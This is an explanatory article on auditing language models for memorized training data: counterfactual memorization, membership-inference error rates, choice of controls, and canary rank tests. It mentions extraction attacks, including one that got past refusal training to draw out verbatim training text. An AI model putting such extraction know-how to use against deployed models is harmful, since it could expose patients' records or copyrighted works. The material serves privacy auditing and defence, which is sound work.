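# Detecting whether a model memorized sensitive or harmful training data or generalized from it

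## What it means for a model to have memorized an item

A model has memorized a training item when it holds information about that item that it would not have predicted without training on it. The item may be a line in a medical record, a page of a novel, a photograph or a set of instructions for making a poison. A model can also produce the same content by generalizing from patterns spread over many items, in which case removing any one of them would change little. A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is generalizing in this sense, because many documents state that fact.

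A regulator who sees a chatbot print somebody's address can't tell from the output alone whether the model memorized the address or generalized from its training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions of memorization based on exact copying, near-exact copying, whether some prompt brings the text out, and how the model's behaviour changes if the text is left out of training. Only the last of these separates memorization from generalization, while the others describe evidence of memorization.

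An item is a member if it or a near-copy of it was in the training data, and a non-member otherwise. Near-copies count because moving two commas in a text hardly changes what a model can learn from it.

### Tokens and likelihood

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate text, the software either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation, called its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the actual tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The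 loss is the average log probability per token, with the sign reversed.

The probability that a model will produce a given passage falls quickly as the passage gets longer. In an example from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a model that gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage in about 0.5% of attempts.

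Suppose a patient's record ends with a ten-digit phone number, and a model processes digits one at a time. Trained without the record, the model might give the correct area code a probability of one half, based on the patient's town, and each of the other seven digits a probability of 1/10. The likelihood of the full number is then 0.5 × (1/10)^7, or one in twenty million. Trained with the record, the model might give each of the ten correct digits a probability of 95%, which makes the likelihood 0.95^10, or about 60%. Generalization accounts for the first likelihood, and memorization accounts for the roughly twelve-million-fold increase.

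The likelihood per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. *TokSuite* (2025) describes a tokenizer that splits "username12345" into "username", "1", "23" and "45". If a whole string has a likelihood of 60%, the geometric mean per token is 95% when the string is split into ten tokens and 88% when it is split into four. Comparisons between models with different tokenizers should therefore use the likelihood of the whole string.

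### The counterfactual question

To separate memorization from generalization, one has to ask whether the model would have done as well on the item had its developer trained it without the item. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wrote this down for classifiers: the probability that the trained model gives an example its recorded label, minus the same probability after training on the dataset with that one example removed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the idea over to language models. They define the counterfactual memorization of an item x as

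mem(x) = E( M(A(S), x), given that x is in S ) − E( M(A(S), x), given that x is not in S )

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that the training procedure A produces from S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. For M, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in x that the model ranks first, given the correct preceding text. *TRAP* (2026) uses the average log-probability instead, which also increases when a token's probability rises from 1% to 40%, a change that may not affect the ranking.

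Suppose an auditor trains eight small models on random halves of a dataset, arranged so that each of the items below falls into four of the eight halves. With invented accuracies, the calculation looks like this:

| Item | Four models trained with it | Mean | Four models trained without it | Mean | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's phone number | 1.00, 0.90, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
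| Passage from a banned manual | 0.70, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Sentence found in many textbooks | 1.00, 0.90, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90, 1.00, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The phone number and the textbook sentence both score 0.95 in the models trained on them, so they can be distinguished only by their scores in the other four models. The manual passage is an intermediate case, because no model reproduces it but including it in the training data raises accuracy by 0.20.

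The same set of models can be used to score every item, so there is no need to train a new pair for each one. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. An old press notice typed in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-options report that follows a website's template scored 0.04, since a model can learn nearly all of it from other reports that use the same template. Rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely once each group had about 96 models, but varied a lot with six. *TRAP* points out that an estimate from a single pair of models is right on average but noisy in any one case.

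The score averages over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure. An auditor usually has one deployed model and wants to know whether that model memorized the item. In practice, the auditor can instead compare the model's performance on the item with that of a similar model trained without it (a reference model), or with the model's own performance on matched items that were not in its training data (controls).

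The memorization score also depends on what one removes from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 documents with near-copies in their news data. For these documents, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), because the models trained without one copy were still trained on the rest. An auditor who removed only one note at a time would therefore clear a model that can recite a patient's history from forty near-identical notes. The right test in that case is to remove every note about the patient.

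Some researchers also dispute the baseline. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) imagine two people who learn a German paragraph by heart, only one of whom speaks German. The German speaker needs less rote memory to recite it. They therefore propose a stricter measure, which subtracts the best prediction that a model reaches without the string at any point in training. When they trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language, a fixed loss threshold flagged the most frequent of three strings as memorized first and the rarest last, but the counterfactual comparison gave the reverse order.

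Feldman argues that a model must memorize some training examples to be accurate. Real data contain many rare kinds of example, many of which appear only once in a training set. A learning algorithm cannot tell from one example whether others of its kind will appear in use, so it has to fit all such examples to do well on the kinds that recur. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that does not fit them falls short of the optimum by about 7%. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supported this argument with evidence from trained networks, in which some memorized examples significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test images. However, the argument is about memorizing labels and does not explain why a model would need to memorize content such as phone numbers.

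### Reproduction as evidence

A hospital's model can print a patient's correct phone number without having memorized that patient's record. The number may have been in the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be. When they instructed the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages, it repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 non-training passages at the same rate. Or the number may be the clinic's switchboard number, which appears in every record. Shared text like this is common in medicine. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, then prompted it with details of a patient's latest appointment. Of the tokens it copied from that patient's notes, 36% were template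 text, such as lists of normal findings.

The same experiment shows that failing to reproduce an item from one prompt is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. When the prompt held only publicly known details such as age and occupation, 4.8% of the generated text matched the patient's notes. With the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice location, 95.9% of the generations contained at least one copied stretch of 30 tokens or more. Ronaghi and colleagues also tested whether the output revealed sensitive diagnoses, comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. With public details, the model did equally well for both groups, which suggests it was guessing from demographics. With the appointment details, it did better for the training patients by 0.223, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

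A model can legitimately infer a diagnosis from other facts about a person more often than it can infer a phone number. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) want a model to suggest tuberculosis when a 36-year-old has a cough and is losing weight, but not to suggest it for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee just because the training data recorded that person's tuberculosis.

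A model may complete a passage from a banned manual even after a developer has filtered the manual out of the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected the 50-token sequences whose second half a model could complete from the first, deleted those sequences from the data, and trained again from scratch. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Every one of these that they looked up had near-copies in the original data, which an exact-match filter does not catch. Under the strictest filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the models still completed about 1%, and more of these were predictable patterns such as counting in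 Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal with 1,000 sequences on the open model OLMo-2-1B and found many software licences and other boilerplate among the texts that the model could complete.

The model may therefore have completed the manual passage from quotations and reprints that the filter missed, in which case it did memorize the passage, or from stock phrasing. Cooper and colleagues argue that the 40% figure doesn't undermine extraction evidence in general, because the experiment counts near-copies as non-members. Their objection is sound under the definition of membership used here, but copies that the filter missed are still a problem for the developer.

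A model's refusal to print the manual is also weak evidence that it hasn't memorized it. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but this training may not erase the text. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack that made models with such training emit up to 150 times as many verbatim training sequences as typical queries did. Even when a model doesn't refuse, memorized text may be too improbable to appear in its output. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, judged by a probability threshold set on a later novel by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

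A well-trained model should get a textbook fact right anyway. Ghosh and colleagues remark that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without needing that exact string in the training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example prompt "The murder was committed by". The continuation "John Doe" may well be in the training data, but its high probability may still come from its being a common placeholder name. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion labelled memorized were merely common by their measure.

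Failure to reproduce a sentence is also misleading here, because the model may still have memorized it. If fifty textbooks in the training data each state the boiling point of water differently, the model spreads its probability over all the versions. One book's exact sentence might get 1%. Greedy decoding would never produce that sentence, even though a comparable sentence from a book outside the training data might have a probability of only one in a million.

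### Five claims and the access they need

An audit can test five different claims, and people often argue for one of them with evidence for another.

| Claim | Direct way to establish it | Access needed | Substitute with less access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item was in the training data | Search the data for the item and its near-copies | Training data | Membership inference, a statistical test that usually needs probabilities |
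| The model memorized the item | Compare models trained with and without it | Training data and the ability to retrain | Compare its probability with those of controls, or with a reference model's |
| A person could extract the item at realistic cost | Prompt the model within a fixed budget and rule out predictability with controls | Outputs; probabilities make the estimate exact | None needed |
| The developer used a certain collection | Search the data for the collection | Training data | Pool weak signals from many items, usually probabilities, against matched controls |
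| The model has a capability to which the data contributed | Test the capability in models trained with and without the data | Outputs for the capability; training data and retraining for the contribution | Estimate the contribution from the weights and the training data |

Any user can get a model's outputs. Probabilities are more useful when auditors can get them for any text they choose. An auditor with the weights, the model's numerical parameters, can compute those probabilities, examine the model's internals, and train it further. Retraining is the rarest kind of access. Tiwari and colleagues call it impractical for production models, and their own check on 50 sequences took 50 extra training runs of a small model. They also have a test that takes less computation. It compares a continuation's probability after its own opening with its average probability after other openings sampled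 from the training data, so it needs only probabilities and a sample of those openings. Over the 50 sequences, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

If an item can be extracted from a model, the model has memorized it, and if the model has memorized it, the item was in the training data (membership). Neither inference works in reverse. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used, and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books. A publisher could therefore be right that a developer used its catalogue, yet find almost none of it in the model.

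Whether extracting an item is realistic depends partly on how many attempts it takes. If a model produces the item with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1%, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance. At p = 10^-21, which can still be far above the probability of controls, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for items that pass the comparison with controls and can also be extracted within a realistic number of queries.

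Claims about capabilities are the least tied to any single document. Zhang and colleagues extended their formula to measure how training on one document changes performance on another, which they called counterfactual influence. For most of their test documents, every training document had an influence close to zero. A model's competence in chemistry may likewise depend on thousands of papers, none of which it could recite, so testing which training data contributed to it requires removing large groups of documents.

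### Error rates

A membership test scores each item and labels it a member if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three non-members score 7, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 5, the test correctly labels two of the three members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 67%, and wrongly labels one of the three non-members as a member, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 33%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 33%. For a memorization test, the FPR is likewise the share of non-members that the test wrongly labels as memorized.

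The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. In the example, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. Researchers like the AUC for comparing tests, but it is a poor basis for individual accusations. A test that identifies 5% of members without a false alarm, and has no information about the rest, has an AUC of only about 0.53, yet its few positive results are sound. Another test may have an AUC of 0.8 but raise false alarms at every useful threshold. The TPR at a very low FPR is the better measure for individual accusations.

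Prevalence is the share of members among the items that the auditor screens. It does not affect the TPR or FPR, but it does affect precision, the share of positive calls that are correct. If a test did well on a sample that was half members, most of its positive calls can still be wrong where members are rare. The same holds for tests that predict a diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues report precision for an evaluation group in which 45.5% of patients had HIV, compared with 0.99% of patients in the training corpus.

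## Choosing known non-members and reference models

An auditor needs a baseline from reference models or controls to judge whether a model memorized an item. Suppose a hospital's model has a loss of 1.8 on a patient's record. If five reference models have losses between 2.4 and 2.6, the hospital's model probably memorized something. If their losses are between 1.7 and 1.9, the record is just easy to predict.

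Reference models account for the difficulty of the tested item, but large ones are often too expensive to train, as Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) note in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. Outside auditors mostly rely on known non-members as controls, because this requires access only to the deployed model. Most of the errors described in this section come from controls that differ from the tested item in a way the auditor overlooked.

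### The null hypothesis that nobody can sample

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an outsider can't get a sound baseline for a closed production model. They treat membership inference as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the item. They imagine a developer who collects a dataset containing the item, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete the item before training. The FPR for that item is the share of training runs without it in which the test would still classify it as a member.

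Measuring the test's false positive rate requires training many models on the developer's dataset without the item. An outsider doesn't know the dataset or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the training runs anyway. A publisher who accuses a developer of training on its work therefore can't tell a court how often the test gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on that work.

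The usual substitute is to run the test on known non-members and count the false alarms. This measures the false positive rate across items in one model, which can differ from the rate across training runs for one item. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that when a developer leaves out a certain article, half of all training runs still produce a model with a loss of 0 on it, and the other half produce a loss of 1. Every other non-member always has a loss of 1. A test that labels anything with a loss below 0.5 a member will be wrong about the article in half of all runs, but its measured false positive rate on the other non-members is zero. An auditor with only one model can't tell whether it came from one of those runs. The owner can avoid this problem by picking the item at random from equally likely alternatives before releasing it, as with canaries, because the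 probability of an unlucky pick is then known.

### Controls that anyone can tell apart without the model

Auditors often take their known non-members from text written after the model's training cutoff. Such text is usually outside the training data, but it also mentions newer events and uses newer words. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how much these differences matter on eight published datasets for evaluating membership inference. They compared the best published attack on each dataset with "blind" classifiers, which judge the text without querying a model.

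| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017; from 2023 on | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Excerpts from older books; from books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Articles from before March 2020; from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
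| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020; from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months | Papers from before March 2023; from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023; from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Captions of web images, mainly English; captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
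| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before February 2019; added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The classifiers are crude. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 identifies 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and counting words identifies more. For the arXiv papers, Das and colleagues labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

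Members and non-members could still be told apart in the other datasets, despite careful matching. Both groups in the Gutenberg set were restricted to books published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had at some point changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", which revealed when it had added each book. Even using only the books' text, the blind classifier had a TPR of 16.6% at a 1% FPR. A check on LAION-MI had found that its two groups looked alike on average, but machine translation had removed stray Russian letters and unusual spaces from the non-members, so captions containing them were nearly always members.

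On three of the datasets, the blind classifier scores higher by less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, its AUC falls to 0.803, below the attack's, when its training and test data share no authors. So the results don't prove that the attacks detect nothing, but a good score on these datasets is still no evidence that an attack detects membership.

An auditor can narrow the gap by comparing items from just before the cutoff with items from just after it. Even then, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file label from a computer-vision conference. Zhang, Das and colleagues add that this approach works only for items published shortly before the cutoff, and that the stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may be newer than its stated cutoff. The developer may also have copied the source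 a year before the cutoff, which would make all the supposed members non-members. The items a model is most likely to have memorized are older ones, which other websites have had time to copy.

### What publication does to the rest of the data

An author could instead compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, which the developer can't have had. The final version is usually more polished, and that alone may make it more predictable to a model. Zhang, Das and colleagues think a more serious problem is that other people write about a text after it is published.

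Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps the encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, so the comparison will wrongly suggest that the developer trained on the books. A fair baseline would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web and training the model again.

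For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a novel is poor evidence that the developer trained it on the novel, although some authors have cited this ability in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The objection is strongest for famous works and weak for a medical record that nobody outside the hospital has read.

### Near-copies and mosaic memory

Near-copies count as members, so the definition of a non-member needs a threshold for similarity. Cooper and colleagues set a passage length, a measure of difference such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance. A passage is then a non-member only if the training data contain no passage within that tolerance.

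Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) show in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that memorization doesn't follow any such line. They put artificial 100-token sequences into the training data of four small language models, along with altered copies of each sequence. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made the original equally easy to detect with membership inference. An altered copy with 10 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half the tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, a copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens was worth 0.83. Shilov and colleagues call this piecing together of similar fragments "mosaic memory".

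How much a paraphrase adds to memorization depends mainly on how much wording it shares with the original. Paraphrases written by three chat models were worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original phrases were worth more. Larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning, but this experiment could not test that.

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens from which near-identical documents had already been removed. They picked 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times and estimated that each had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits. A common cleaning rule deletes everything that shares a 50-token stretch with the original, but it would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. Most text has far fewer near-copies, but templates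 produce many. For example, Wikipedia's articles on French communes differ in little more than the name and a few figures.

Near-copies complicate studies that relate memorization to the number of exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile, a public dataset, had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens replaced. For 10% of them, near-copies were as numerous as exact copies, so counting only exact copies missed half of the total.

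Membership tests also wrongly flag non-members that resemble a member. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied image classifiers and found that the FPR on lookalikes of the identified members could be several thousand times the rate over the whole dataset. They imagine a trial in which an auditor uses a test with a very low reported FPR to show that a company trained on certain private photographs. The company then gives the judge similar photographs taken after training, and the test flags those too. If near-copies are defined loosely, some lookalikes would count as near-copies, and the test would be right to flag them. For the rest, Rezaei and Liu conclude that the test can show which group of images a model memorized, but not which images in the group were members. They want the FPR measured on the group that the disputed item belongs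 to, much as forensic scientists adjust the odds of a DNA match for ancestry.

However, controls can be too similar to the item being tested. If the model memorized a photograph, its scores on slight variations rise too, so the photograph no longer stands out. Rita and colleagues saw this when they used an image generator to produce variations as controls. Lightly edited variations scored like members, while the scores of more heavily edited ones were closer to those from models trained without the photograph.

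### Controls that quote older text

A book published after the training cutoff can contain passages that the model was trained on. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series, as a control for *The Hunger Games*, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Llama 3.1 70B gives these quotations a high probability because they are in effect members of the training data. The researchers therefore searched the web for the control's highest-scoring passages and removed those that came from older sources before setting a threshold. New Wikipedia entries can also contain older text. OLMo 2 32B was tested on 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 and completed one 50-token continuation word for word, which was reused text.

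Cooper and colleagues point out that contaminated controls raise the threshold, so the test misses memorized items, while controls that are harder to predict than the tested item lower it, so the test raises too many false alarms. They call contamination "conservative", which is right when the auditor is trying to prove memorization, but contamination favors a developer who is trying to show that its model memorized nothing.

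Quotations in the tested book also need care. If a novel from the training data quotes a famous poem, a high probability for those lines shows that the model memorized the poem, possibly from another source.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment: a coin flip decides which items go into the training data | Somebody controls the data before training | Cannot be done afterwards |
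| Matching on source, format, length and difficulty | No other difference affects the scores | Differences that nobody thought to match |
| A later work by the same author | The author's style and subject have not changed, and the work is free of old text | Authors who write nothing new |
| A retrained reference model | Access to the training recipe and a very similar data mixture | Cost; related documents also shift the scores |

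Random assignment requires the fewest assumptions about the items. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split the data at random, such as those trained on The Pile or the DataComp collections. If a developer filtered the training set after the split, the auditor has to apply the same filter to the held-out set.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, combined random assignment with matching and a reference model. They repeated the last training stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs, and used the developer's run as the reference. In one group, they paired papers extracted from LaTeX source files with papers extracted from PDFs. The reference model, trained on neither, separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.84. When both papers were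 in the same format, the AUC fell to about 0.48, so the apparent signal came from the formatting.

Their results also show why a reference model doesn't replace controls. The partner papers, which were never inserted, had an average log probability per token 0.042 higher under the new model than under the reference model, apparently because the new model had trained on many similar papers. The inserted arXiv papers gained 0.023 more than their partners. An auditor who ignored the partners' gain would mistake a model's familiarity with a field for evidence that it had trained on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted with non-members from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

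The reference model must also be close to the one under test. With the developer's matching run as the reference, the AUC was 0.767. A run on the same data in a different order gave 0.745, while the published checkpoint from before the final stage gave 0.603. An outsider who has to guess the data mixture should expect an AUC somewhat below 0.745.

New books by the same author are suitable controls for claims about whole books, but dead authors such as Arthur Conan Doyle have none. For these cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using recent mysteries by other authors or general prose, and stating that the match is looser. They also try a stricter rule, which applies the highest threshold from any of their book pairs to every book.

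### How far randomized studies answer the objection

The OLMo 2 experiment includes a real model trained without the inserted documents, so it does what Zhang, Das and colleagues say an outsider can't do. The coin flip removes any systematic difference between members and controls. It also accounts for the effect of publication, since both documents in a pair were public before the flip and other people were equally free to write about either.

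The experiment also suggests that "bad" models are less of a worry than the extreme example implies. On documents that neither run had inserted, two official runs with different data orders differed by 0.0001 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The shifts that the insertions caused in the held-out partners varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. However, the experiment used one small model, and the runs differed only in their final stage.

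The objection still applies to closed models. Zhang, Das and colleagues had already noted that a false positive rate (FPR) measured on a model with known training data holds for that model and those data, and the OLMo 2 results don't show that it carries over to ChatGPT. Zhang, Das and colleagues instead accept evidence from random canaries, hidden statistical marks in the text (watermarks), and long verbatim extraction. They also accept membership inference when the tester controls the training, or as a quick filter before a person checks each result.

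Their argument for extraction is less strict than their argument against membership inference. They don't sample the null hypothesis for extraction either, but assume that a model trained without a long, unpredictable passage would almost never produce it. This is reasonable because a long passage has so many plausible alternatives, but it still relies on a judgement about how predictable the text is, which controls can help check.

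### A checklist for comparison sets

Someone judging another person's result can ask for the following:

- A rule for choosing controls that the auditor fixed before seeing any scores.
- A blind classifier trained on words, dates and formatting, and tested on items held back from its training. It should do no better than guessing, including at a low FPR, because groups that match on average can still differ in their unusual items.
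- The same test run on a model trained on neither group, where the AUC should be close to 0.5.
- A search for near-copies, with the tolerance stated. Banaei and colleagues searched all of the training data for shared stretches of 40 words or more and replaced 156 candidates. If the training data are secret, the auditor should at least look up the highest-scoring controls on the web.
- An FPR for controls from the same narrow group as the accused item, such as the same clinic, genre or website.
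- The complete procedure applied to the controls. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes a study that fine-tuned models and measured how much of various books they reproduced, but never ran the same fine-tuning, prompting and matching on books from after the training date. Its control experiment, which fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested books by other authors, could not show how much of the measured text was a false positive.
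- Enough controls for the claimed rate. If none of 100 independent controls triggers a false alarm, the true FPR could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence.
- For a well-known work, separate results for passages that other people rarely quote or discuss.

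## Planting canaries before training

Someone who controls the data before training can randomly draw an artificial item, called a canary, from a known set and add it to the training data. The remaining items serve as controls, because only chance determined which item was added.

### The rank test

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed the method to test text-completion models. An auditor follows five steps:

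1. Choose a format with a blank, such as "The random number is ___", and list the set X of everything that could fill the blank.
2. Draw one member of X, giving each the same chance, and keep a dated record of the draw.
3. Insert the completed text into the training data a chosen number of times. Several canaries with different numbers of copies will show how memorization grows with repetition.
4. Train the model with exactly the settings planned for the final version, since these affect memorization too.
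5. Compute the model's loss on the canary and on the alternatives, and rank them from the lowest loss up.

Suppose the auditor decides beforehand to call the canary a member if it ranks k-th or better. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove a limit on how often this test gives a false alarm. Take any model that the developer trained without the canary. The model puts the members of X in some order, and at most k of them can occupy the first k places. The auditor drew the canary uniformly, and the model does not depend on the draw, so the chance that the canary is among those k is at most k divided by the size of X. This is true of every model that the training could have produced, so it is also true on average:

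FPR ≤ k / |X|

If a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to an article, |X| is one billion. If that identifier ranks first, it is evidence of training with a false positive rate of at most one in a billion. If the publisher accepts a false positive rate of 1%, any rank in the top ten million is enough. The publisher can establish these limits without retraining the developer's model.

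Scoring a billion strings often takes too much compute, but the auditor can sample n alternatives instead. If the model never trained on the canary, the canary is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and the limit becomes k / (n + 1). Ranking first against 9,999 sampled alternatives therefore supports an FPR no lower than one in 10,000.

The alternatives that a canary is ranked against must share any part of it that the auditor fixed. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes a test that ranks each planted network address against 100 variants with the same prefix, so that learning the prefix alone doesn't improve the address's rank.

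The proof also requires that the draw affect the model only through the publisher's data. If other websites quote the identifier, a good rank still shows that the model learned it, but the model may have learned it from those websites. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding the identifier in a page's code, where crawlers will collect it but people won't read it.

### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a score called exposure:

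exposure = log2 |X| − log2 (rank)

In their example, they added "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters on it. Among the billion possible numbers, the canary ranked first, so its exposure was log2(10^9) − log2(1), or 29.9. The runner-up, 281265117, differs in one digit and was about a fifteenth as probable. Other ranks would have given these results:

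| Rank of the canary | Exposure | Limit on the FPR at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | One in a million |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 1% |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 50% |

Exposure is the FPR limit on a logarithmic scale, and each additional point halves the limit. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates the exposures expected from a model that has memorized nothing. The median is 1, the mean is about 1.44, and a quarter of canaries score above 2, so an average of 1.4 over many canaries is not evidence of memorization. The maximum exposure depends on the size of the candidate set X, so exposures from studies with different candidate sets aren't comparable.

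Carlini and colleagues also estimate exposure by fitting a curve to the losses of sampled alternatives and extending it to the canary's loss. This can distinguish a canary whose loss is slightly lower than every sampled alternative's from one whose loss is much lower. But the estimate can't be treated as a false positive rate, because it depends on the curve's shape in a region with no samples.

Even a canary that ranks first may never appear in the model's output. In the same experiment, the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed a canary that begins with 2. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, with canaries made of random words. Canaries that occurred about once in a billion sequences showed no measurable memorization. One inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of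 10, which ranks it in the top thousandth of the alternatives but is far too low for extraction.

### Canary designs

The FPR limit holds for any canary drawn at random, however strange it looks. The canary's design affects the TPR and how much we can infer from the result about real records.

| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | A nine-digit number | Alternatives are easy to generate | Filters may remove it |
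| Rare tokens | Two rare tokens that never occur together, repeated 30 times | Little else in the data affects it | Real records don't look like this |
| False fact | "The sun rises from the west" | Has a meaning | Needs a set of equally odd alternatives |
| Copyright trap | A machine-written passage hidden in a book | An author can plant it alone | May need very many copies |
| High-temperature text | An oddly worded artificial email | Resembles real records | Must be adapted to the dataset |

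*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a false fact as a canary in prompts, where random hexadecimal strings worked more consistently. To use a false fact in a rank test, an auditor would have to draw it from a list of alternatives, such as 1,000 possible birthplaces for an invented person. For rare tokens, *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) used entries in Gemma 2's vocabulary that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

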